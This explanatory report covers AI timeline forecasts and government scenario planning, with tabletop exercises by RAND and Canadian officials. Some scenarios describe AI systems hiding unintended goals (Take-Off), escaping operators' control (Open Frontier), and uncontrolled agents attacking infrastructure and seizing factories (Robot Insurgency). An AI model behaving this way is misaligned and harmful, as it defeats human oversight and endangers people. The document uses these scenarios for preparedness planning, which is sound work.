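# Planning under deep uncertainty about the timing and scale of AI progress

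## What a planner does not know about AI progress

Governments, companies and funders have to spend money, hire staff and make laws to prepare for advanced AI before they know how capable it will become, or when. Suppose a ministry must decide this winter whether to pay for a new programme to train AI auditors, who would test advanced systems and inspect the companies that build them. Hiring teachers, agreeing a curriculum and graduating the first class will take, say, five years, so the first auditors will start work around the end of 2031. If AI takes over most research and office work in 2027 or 2028, they will arrive too late to affect the change, and may have trained for some tasks that AI already does. If nothing of the kind happens before 2050, the ministry could have spent the money on something more pressing and started the programme later. But it cannot simply postpone the decision,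 because each year of delay pushes the first auditors back by a year. Planners of data centres and power stations face the same problem with larger sums.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Risk, in his sense, is the part of the unknown that a person can calculate by multiplying the probability of an event by the loss if it happens. For example, an insurer with long records of house fires deals in risk. Uncertainty is the part for which nobody has reliable probabilities.

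In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND defined deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. The handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) builds on this definition and places deep uncertainty at the far end of a scale. At the near end, the past is a good guide to the future, as it is for postal deliveries. Further along, a planner can list a few possible futures and give each a probability. Beyond that, the planner can still list the futures but cannot assign probabilities to them. Under deep uncertainty, there are too many plausible futures to list with any confidence, or the planner knows only that a surprise is possible.

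AI progress fits all three parts of the definition. Researchers disagree about the mechanism, especially how much AI that helps with AI research will speed up further progress. They also disagree about the odds and about how to value the outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND synthesis that language models drafted and the human authors checked, points out that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently.

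One objection is that a planner can always assign a probability, and that one who declines to will act on an implicit probability instead. Climate researchers have argued about this for years. Some hold that nobody can derive reliable probabilities for future emissions, while others answer that if experts withhold their estimates, people who know less will supply worse ones. Both points apply to AI. A careful forecaster's probabilities are useful, and several appear below. But the planner has no distribution that the other parties to the decision would also accept, and no record of past successes that would oblige them to accept one.

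Marchau and colleagues use the Channel Tunnel between England and France to show what happens when planners treat the future as settled. Most of the traffic studies left out competition from low-cost airlines and how ferry operators would change their prices in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast. A wider margin of error around the same model would not have helped much, because the model left out the airlines. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that advice based on prediction also carries a political risk, because it can undermine trust in experts when something unexpected happens.

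This does not apply to every choice about AI. An office buying software licences for next year can use ordinary forecasting. Marchau and colleagues recommend more elaborate methods when the uncertainty is deep, the system is complex and the planner has many options.

### When, how far, how fast, and with what effect

Much of the public argument concerns the arrival date of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term that usually means AI able to do most human work at least as well as people do. A single date hides several unknowns. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the following stages:

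- **Capability:** a system with the ability in question exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Deployment:** organisations have built that ability into widely used products and ways of working.
- **Transformation:** the effects begin to show, at a significant scale, in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first is forecasting capability and the second transformation. How long transformation will take to follow capability is also uncertain. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own roll-out. Antena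 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* quotes the risk-management specialist Malcolm Murray, who expects the inertia of the real world to delay complete social change. Fast sign-ups are consistent with his view, because a hospital or a court may need years to reorganise its work even if people can open an account in a minute.

A planner also does not know how capable AI will become. Progress could stop, temporarily or permanently, at systems that write software very well but do other work badly, a profile specialists call jagged. Sarma and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that current investment and improvement will continue, but they concede that a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit or a public backlash could end this trend, as happened in earlier "AI winters".

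Which of these unknowns matters most depends on the policy. The ministry's auditors have to be ready when dangerous capabilities arrive, since a system that can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen may be dangerous before it is widely sold or meets any definition of AGI. A scheme to retrain displaced clerks can respond to economic transformation as it shows up in employment data, which usually leaves more time.

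### The spread of forecasts in late 2026

Current forecasts come from very different groups. The AI Futures Project is a small team best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development by that year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives the team's newest estimates. Metaculus is a public platform that pools its users' predictions. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports the survey round that AI Impacts published in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts, together with "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-range questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the institute's latest dates.

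| Forecast, and when people made it | What has to happen, and on what condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| The same | Top-expert-dominating AI, able to automate all white-collar work. Same assumption | 35–65% before 2028 |
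| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "first general AI system" under the platform's own criteria | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| The same | Every occupation is open to automation | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Counts only futures in which AGI arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

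The institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Its median expert gives that an 80% chance, so a person who held both medians would put only 40% on arrival by 2050. The AI Futures Project announced in August 2026 that its forecasts describe progress as fast as is technically feasible, which it had not made clear before. A government that may slow development therefore cannot read them as plain predictions. AI Impacts published its survey answers more than 18 months after collecting them. They come from 1,580 researchers, about 10% of those asked, and according to its paper, staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented.

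Definitions explain part of the spread. In July, the Metaculus forecast for a "weakly general" system was August 2028, four years earlier than for the fuller version. In a single AI Impacts survey, the dates for machine intelligence and for the automation of occupations are 56 years apart, although machines that did every task better and more cheaply would seem able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues, writing about the previous round, take the later date to include economic deployment as well as capability. According to the survey paper, the reason for the gap is unclear, and wording may contribute. A planner should therefore distrust any single date from such a survey.

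Researchers disagree a great deal about when AGI will arrive even when they are given the same definition. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews gave 103 researchers one definition of AGI, a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. As Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports, 22.3% answered that it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that people can differ this much under one definition. The AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute also have fairly similar targets, since both concern expert-level performance across non-physical work, yet their dates are about twenty years apart. The different conditions account for some of that gap, and the institute's panel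 answered half a year earlier, but most of the rest looks like real disagreement about AI. Sarma and colleagues observe such disagreement even among people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data.

The forecasts also change too quickly and by too much for a five-year training programme to follow. In late December 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast fully autonomous programming in the early 2030s, later than in its scenario. In April, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its best-known forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for an Automated Coder (an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers) from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the whole team expected the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

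The November change came mostly from one piece of evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the rate on the company's benchmark index at 1.9 times that before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI assistance alone now accounts for a 1.7-times speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman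 researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline.

Many forecasts also lean on METR's "time horizon", a measure of how long a task an AI system can complete. METR times skilled people on tasks that range from a few seconds of a programmer's work to problems that occupy an expert for eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. It then estimates the length of task at which a given model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person rather than the model. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, the horizon in December 2025 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The type of task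 matters as much as the success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts horizons about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on a random selection of AI companies' internal tasks. Nobody knows what horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, which makes the measure harder to use as a trigger for policy.

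### Lead time and thin evidence

Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and having it working. For the ministry's auditors, it is five years. To be ready for AI that arrives at the end of 2027, the ministry would have had to start at the end of 2022. For an arrival in October 2032, it has until October 2027 to start, and for an arrival in 2050, it has until 2045. These three arrival dates alone give deadlines ranging from four years ago to almost two decades from now.

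Waiting for clear evidence works only if the warning time is at least as long as the lead time. The warning time runs from when the evidence convinces decision-makers to when the capability arrives. If Lifland and colleagues are right, and if METR's report is the evidence that convinces decision-makers, the warning time is about a year. That might be long enough to issue an emergency order or transfer existing staff, but it is too short to establish a new profession.

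Planners who act now must rely on poor evidence, as the METR report shows. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR puts the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement, and growth in the earlier years of the comparison may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, which METR treats as very weak evidence. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but has no confidence in that finding. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to take more on trust than METR would like.

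Waiting may not solve this problem. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the cuts on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster. That argument is reasonable, and it will still apply next year. As long as most of the research happens inside companies with reasons for secrecy, public evidence may stay thin until the capability is in use.

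A planner who acts early may put money into the wrong buildings and write rules for systems that never appear, but one who waits may act too late to make a difference. Mowshowitz sets a sensible minimum by rejecting any plan that needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, and any plan that assumes 2027 and has no fallback if the date passes. Sarma and colleagues give similar advice, comparing AI with the military contingencies that defence staffs prepare for without first agreeing on the odds. The philosopher Toby Ord also argues for planning across a broad range of dates. This advice doesn't settle whether the ministry should fund its auditors, but it does rule out basing the decision on one favoured forecast.

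Marchau and colleagues propose replacing the older habit of "predict-then-act" with "monitor and adapt", which means taking a first step that is tolerable in many futures, watching events, and changing course as knowledge grows. A planner who works this way first builds scenarios, which are coherent accounts of possible futures, and tests candidate policies against them, sometimes in exercises where officials have to act a scenario out. The planner then chooses a plan even though nobody agrees on the probabilities, and decides how to divide effort between early and late arrival. Large commitments to computing and power need separate treatment because they are hard to reverse. The planner also separates public measures worth having on any timeline from those that make sense on only one, then fixes in advance which observations will prompt a change of plan. Last, the planner decides what to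 publish and whether to offer readers one future or several, because companies and governments read AI forecasts and may speed up or slow down in response, a complication that the Channel Tunnel's forecasters hardly faced.

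## Building AI scenarios and testing policies against them

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, began writing scenarios in the 1950s. He described step by step how a nuclear war might start and unfold, so that officers and officials would think through events nobody had experienced. Around 1970, a team under Pierre Wack adapted the method for business at the oil company Shell. In one of the team's scenarios, oil-producing countries restricted supply and forced up the price. When they did so in October 1973, Shell's managers had already discussed what they would do. Most of this account comes from Shell's own planners, and nobody can say how the company would have fared without the scenarios. Wack thought his first attempts had failed, because they only gave high and low values for things managers already knew were uncertain. He concluded that a scenario must explain why events would take a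 particular course, so that managers question their own assumptions.

### How the UK government built its first set

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises ministers and officials on science and long-term planning. It wrote its first AI scenarios quickly, to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) sets out the method.

The team listed 27 unknowns and grouped them into five critical uncertainties, or very important factors whose course nobody knows: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. It then wrote two extreme but plausible outcomes for each in 2030. For access, one outcome was that large technology companies control the best models, and the other was that start-ups and open-source developers run their own. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations.

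Thirty-two scenarios are too many for a workshop, so the team checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that did not make sense. This technique, called morphological analysis, reduces the reading because one impossible pair of outcomes rules out eight of the 32 combinations. Thirteen remained, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The team then wrote a full story for each and scored it from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. More than 70 people from universities, industry and government contributed.

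GO-Science admitted that two outcomes per uncertainty was unrealistically simple, but it needed that limit to keep the number of scenarios manageable. It deliberately left out new UK policies so that officials could test a regulation in a world that did not already contain it. It also chose not to include a mostly pleasant future, because most of the experts believed that AI would go well only if governments acted.

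### What changed in 2026

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the first set in June. The team kept the five uncertainties with small changes and added a sixth by separating labour displacement from adoption, since a firm can use AI everywhere without dismissing anyone. These are the scores:

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
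|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score can be good or bad. A 5 for labour displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers, while a 5 for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and anyone can afford the best models.

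The scenarios follow three capability trajectories. In the first two scenarios, progress slows, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the next two, progress continues, and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, progress accelerates, and from 2029 AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The two middle scenarios are the most instructive pair because their AI is equally capable but their economies differ. In Augmented Growth, laws, habits and a shortage of computing power keep people in charge of most tasks, firms use AI to produce more, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, AI raises unemployment to recession levels, only half of the people it replaces find new work, and most of the profits go abroad. Even exact knowledge of how capable AI will be in 2030 would therefore not be enough for an official to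 decide whether to prepare for a boom or a slump.

An annex to the 2026 report compares the new scenarios with the old ones, and some of the changes look like corrections. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scored only 3 for use. Its successor, Transformation Economy, scores 5 for adoption because, as GO-Science now points out, AI cannot displace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored 4 for safety even though its AI system might be too general to test fully. Its successor, Take-Off, scores 1. Both of the old combinations had passed the consistency check and the expert vote, so a set of scenarios can pass the whole procedure and still include some that are internally inconsistent.

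Other changes reflect what GO-Science had learned about AI since 2023. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, because developers could find many new uses for existing models even if the models stopped improving much. "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and GO-Science lowered its capability score from 3 to 1 so that it would represent a slowdown. GO-Science also added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, and merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into Take-Off because the two overlapped.

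The merger dropped the old scenario's combination of the most capable AI with the most open access. In the 2026 set, distribution scores 5 only where capability scores 1, so officials cannot use the set to test a policy against extremely powerful models that anyone can download. The scores are also rough judgements, and GO-Science does not always apply them consistently. For example, the annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, but the scenario itself has a 3.

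### One policy in five futures

GO-Science recommends three exercises: backcasting, stress testing and shock testing. Suppose the ministry planning to train AI auditors is British and its first class will start work at the end of 2031. GO-Science did not test this policy, so the verdicts below are inferences from its scenarios.

Backcasting starts from a future the government wants and works backwards to the steps that would produce it. Suppose the ministry wants independent auditors to inspect every hospital AI system by the end of 2030. With a five-year lead time, the programme would have had to start by the end of 2025. That date has passed, so the ministry will need people who already have most of the skills. Backcasting also separates the steps Britain controls, such as paying for courses, from those it can only influence, such as whether American companies let British auditors examine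 their models.

A stress test takes the plan as it stands and asks, for each scenario, whether it still works and where it fails.

In **Slow Burn**, the plan works fairly well. AI systems still need people to step in occasionally, and auditing AI is one of the few new kinds of job. Because progress is slow, most of what students learn in 2028 is still useful in 2031. But firms use AI less than in any other scenario, and a market crash in 2028 cuts business investment, so graduates may find few jobs.

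In **Open Frontier**, the need for auditors is urgent well before 2031. Businesses download cheap models and adapt them, anyone can remove the safeguards, and some AI systems have escaped their operators' control. An auditor who inspected only the original developers would miss much of the danger. The course would therefore have to cover the banks and hospitals that run the models. Some of those models would come from Chinese developers over whom Western regulators have little power.

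The plan does best in **Augmented Growth**. Britain's allies share safety standards for the most capable systems but struggle to confirm that everyone complies, which is a job for auditors. AI agents do most detailed work in this future, so graduates would probably direct agents that do the testing. A course that mainly taught manual software testing would be out of date.

In **Transformation Economy** the ministry has trained the wrong people. Many sectors have stopped hiring beginners but still want experts. Two American companies run the systems most people rely on, and Britain has little bargaining power to demand access to them. Falling tax revenue may also threaten the programme's budget. A short course that turned experienced engineers into auditors would suit this job market better, though such engineers are scarce and the ministry would have to compete for them.

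The plan fails in **Take-Off**, where AI has outperformed human experts for at least two years by the end of 2031. The leading system has goals its developers did not intend, hides them well, and reasons in ways people can no longer check. An American public-private partnership controls the best systems, and Britain gets limited access only after several months. A few specialists with good access before 2029 might notice something was wrong, but a class of graduates two years later could do very little.

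The full programme is therefore clearly worthwhile in only two of the five scenarios. A short conversion course for experienced engineers could supply auditors in time for Open Frontier and Transformation Economy, and perhaps a few before Take-Off. An early agreement on access to foreign companies' models would help in most of the scenarios. The ministry could start with these two measures and redesign the longer course to make it easier to change. However, the scenarios stop in 2030, a year before the first class starts work. GO-Science adds a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario but warns that the outcomes become much less certain.

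Shock testing checks how well the plan would work after a sudden surprise. GO-Science's guidance covers failed policies, trends that stop and unexpected events. Its example of a failed policy would hurt the ministry most. In that example, governments and leading companies agree on safety checks, but the checks do not work because nobody can test a general system in every possible use. The auditors would then be certifying systems whose safety they could not establish. The ministry could prepare by funding research on testing methods as well as teaching the existing ones. In GO-Science's example of a trend that stops, one company moves so far ahead that its rivals cannot catch up. British inspections would then depend on that company's cooperation.

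### The health department's version

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own use, and GO-Science presents this as a model for others. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable, rather than treating capability as uncertain, because it saw the strategic question as how the UK would deploy and govern advanced AI and capture its value. It therefore kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended all three further into the future.

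The department then adapted the other uncertainties to health and care. Access now covered whether the service has the infrastructure to use AI at scale, and how dependent on suppliers that would make it. Adoption now included the risk of being locked into one company's platform. The department compared the three futures for their effects on the health system, the care system, patients' experience, the workforce and equity. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, and revised the scenarios based on a systematic analysis of the transcripts.

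This made the scenarios far more useful to people who run hospitals. But the department dropped the two futures in which a large investment in AI was most likely to disappoint. In Slow Burn, public opposition deters some uses of AI in healthcare, and many start-ups collapse after the crash of 2028, possibly including some of the health service's suppliers. In Open Frontier, AI-enabled attacks frequently disrupt critical infrastructure even though AI has improved more slowly. A plan that works in the three remaining futures may still fail in either of these.

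### Other ways to build a set

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, built its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, modelling them on recent ones from RAND and Shell, among others. CFG started with 25 factors that could change a major policy or investment decision, then cut them to nine by removing those that were mainly causes or consequences of the others. Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question with a fairly exact threshold. One is whether AI becomes able to speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced models.

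Nine such questions give 512 combinations. CFG staff removed combinations containing pairs or triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers, then grouped the rest into about ten storylines. A panel of 20 experts, none of them invited from industry, criticised the drafts. In the first version, an arms race between the United States and China led to acute conflict. Panel members argued that it could also become a long stand-off, so CFG wrote both endings. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the five resulting scenarios, which range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

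Some of CFG's choices conflict with GO-Science's. CFG left out job losses as a core factor because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, whereas GO-Science treated them as a separate uncertainty. GO-Science's choice suits an employment ministry better, as its two middle scenarios show. CFG also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not make AI a top security priority unless AI research were automated. But in GO-Science's Open Frontier scenario, the world splits into American and Chinese spheres, with export controls and constant cyberattacks, even though AI progress slows. Checking scenarios for consistency therefore relies on contestable beliefs about politics as well as on logic.

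The choice of scenarios can also favour a particular policy. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because it thought misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the set small. It did not consider such futures unlikely. A ministry that tested a ban on open models against these scenarios would get a result biased in favour of the ban.

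CFG's scenarios have the practical advantage of proceeding year by year. Several share their opening years and diverge only after a particular event, so a reader can see which events to watch for. In CFG's figures, the computing power used in the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year when progress stalls and 3.5 a year when it takes off, and growth slows over time in every scenario. CFG advises readers to compare these paths with one another rather than rely on any single figure.

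The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) takes a simpler approach. It varies the pace of AI progress and uses the OECD's own indicators to define levels of capability. Its four scenarios are Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates, each with some variations. The scenarios are easy to understand and to combine with other assumptions. But a planner testing a jobs policy will still have to make assumptions about how firms and governments would use AI in each one.

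The three sets resemble one another partly because some of the same people advised on them. Hamish Hobbs, first author of the OECD paper, also advised both GO-Science and CFG. Agreement between the sets is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three unconnected teams would be.

### Where the scenarios can mislead

Scenario sets about AI go out of date quickly. In the 2023 set, the lower extreme for capability was AI limited to "call and response" under human oversight. By June 2026, GO-Science was describing increasingly autonomous agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so AI had passed that extreme less than halfway to 2030. In the new set, even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than 2026's. GO-Science had warned that parts of the first set might soon be out of date, and then published it 17 months after the summit it was written for. CFG thinks that even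 a month or two of AI development can substantially change the likely paths.

The fastest scenario in the 2026 set, Take-Off, may already be too slow. In it, AI overtakes human experts from 2029. The AI Futures Project's November forecast puts the chance of a comparable system before 2028 at around one half, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Even someone who thinks that estimate is much too high has reason to test plans against an earlier date. A department can do this by moving Take-Off's dates two years earlier and running the stress test again. For the ministry, even a one-year conversion course might then finish too late.

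GO-Science's scenarios leave out some plausible futures. It generally assumes that firms will use AI more as it becomes more capable, and the lowest adoption score on its two faster trajectories is 4. It concedes that law, culture or limited access could keep the use of very capable AI low. Anyone building data centres or power stations would then have prepared for demand that never came, so these planners should add a sixth scenario with high capability and low adoption.

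People may also pick the scenario that suits them. Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, warned that readers who see three scenarios tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. GO-Science's middle trajectory includes Augmented Growth, the most comfortable future in the set, but it also includes Transformation Economy, which makes the middle harder to treat as safe. The health department kept the middle and the fast end and dropped the slow end. One case is little evidence of how most users behave, and finding out would take experiments.

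The most awkward omission is the government's own response. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches recession levels, crowds protest against AI, and the UK introduces no new policy. GO-Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. Leaving policy out makes sense when a department wants to know what a single measure would add. It works less well for the government as a whole, because each department may test its plan in a world where no other department has acted.

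GO-Science does not keep strictly to the rule either. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the "Five Eyes" countries have agreed on common safety standards. An official could not use this scenario to test whether Britain should join such an agreement, because Britain is one of the Five Eyes and has already joined. CFG's scenarios suit that question better because a multilateral agreement is one of their nine factors, present in some scenarios and absent from others.

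There is little evidence that testing policies against AI scenarios changes those policies. GO-Science reports that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, but it names no policy that a department altered as a result. Its account of the health department's work describes how the scenarios improved, but does not mention any decision that changed because of them.

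*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a clearer example, in which a team at the AI Futures Project wrote its preferred policy into a scenario. In the story, the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman programmer. While drafting it, the team realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, and that much of this technology did not exist. They added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop it, and say that the exercise changed their current policy priorities. But they were free to change their priorities, whereas a government department would also have had to persuade ministers and find the money.

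## What exercises and experiments show about scenario planning

In RAND's short "Day After" exercises, participants play the US president's senior advisers during an AI crisis. RAND had earlier used the format to study nuclear proliferation and attacks on information systems, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*. Richard Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine AI scenarios in about a year. The total is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

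### Rehearsing an AI crisis in Washington

Each exercise takes two hours, and participants need no preparation. Ten to 16 people act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet-level officials work out their advice to the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and an expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. After the group discusses what to recommend, the expert announces how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the group must advise the president again.

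RAND's reports on these exercises all share the main title *Infinite Potential*. The first (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The scenario begins with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American AI company then claims to have passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

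Participants often wanted to help American companies with more capital and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving them access to sensitive or even classified data. They disagreed about China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about AI endangering humanity would have given up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. The discussions kept returning to whether the company really had what it claimed and whether getting there first would bring a lasting advantage, which nobody in the room could answer. Participants who expected a lasting advantage were ready to bypass the government's normal procedures. Predd and colleagues report that participants wanted the government to be able to judge such claims quickly, and to agree on a way of working with AI companies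 before it needed one.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a more violent scenario, Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants said that if China had done it, it was an act of war, and the United States should act before China could exploit the crisis around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped human control, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The government could hardly mobilise against China while also asking for its help.

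In the second half, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories. Every group wanted to strike back but was unsure how. Ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group also wanted to shut down infected machines, but doubted that the government could do this selectively or knew which machines were most at risk. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

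The resulting long list of missing capabilities includes rapid analysis of unfamiliar AI models, a reliable way to trace an attack, backups for finance, food and healthcare, and a private channel to Beijing. One group realised that its whole response depended on telephone and data networks that the AI had probably compromised.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants in total, that used the third scenario, Viral Uplift. In this scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them. Their top priority was better biological surveillance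 and early warning, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

In all three scenarios, participants lacked fast technical advice they could trust. For the ministry's plan to train AI auditors, this supports the short conversion course more than the five-year programme, because a crisis that unfolds in a week calls for a team that already exists.

### A Canadian workshop

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, held a day-long meeting in Ottawa. About 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives, discussed possible futures without having to act them out.

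According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota in *AI National Security Scenarios*, the organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two degrees of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers, then picked five of the 30 resulting combinations as scenarios. In one, AI stalls. In another, it becomes very capable but stops short of AGI. The other three involve superintelligence controlled by several developers, by one, or by nobody. The organisers favoured extreme futures because planners tend to neglect them. They think it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, but they included two scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

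In the stall scenario, participants expected AI to transform national security even if it hardly improved, because many more people and organisations would be using it. They worried that essential services relying on the same few AI systems might fail together, and that security agencies might be too slow to notice when attackers gained an advantage.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort responses into "no regrets" measures, which would probably be useful in several or all of the scenarios, and "necessary bets", which guard against the worst outcomes of a single scenario. The no-regrets measures include protecting whistleblowers, monitoring AI incidents, and keeping spare copies of essential knowledge in case the internet has to shut down. They recommend starting on both lists as soon as possible, arguing that the burden of acting now is small compared with what is at stake.

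However, they give no costs, and some of the bets conflict. They want governments to remove regulatory obstacles in the stall scenario so that people adopt AI quickly. In the scenario just short of AGI, they want countries to agree, if necessary, to limit how far society automates. A government could draft both policies but not carry out both in full.

### What a rehearsal cannot prove

None of these exercises had a control group. Nobody knows whether the participants would have asked for the same capabilities after reading a two-page briefing, or whether the exercise changed what they did when they returned to work.

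The organisers also write the scenario, which determines some of the findings. RAND did not tell participants who had attacked Los Angeles, and they concluded that the United States needed a faster way to identify attackers. They may well be right, but a scenario that named the attacker at the start would have led to different conclusions. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control, which is reasonable for a rehearsal, but the result does not show how likely such an attack is.

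Something similar happened at a workshop in Canada. Three of the five futures given to participants assumed superintelligence by 2030, and the workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. The Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the government of Canada consider* then cites the exercise as having reached that conclusion. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also support the conclusion by arguing that even a 5% chance would be too serious for governments to ignore, but that argument doesn't depend on the workshop.

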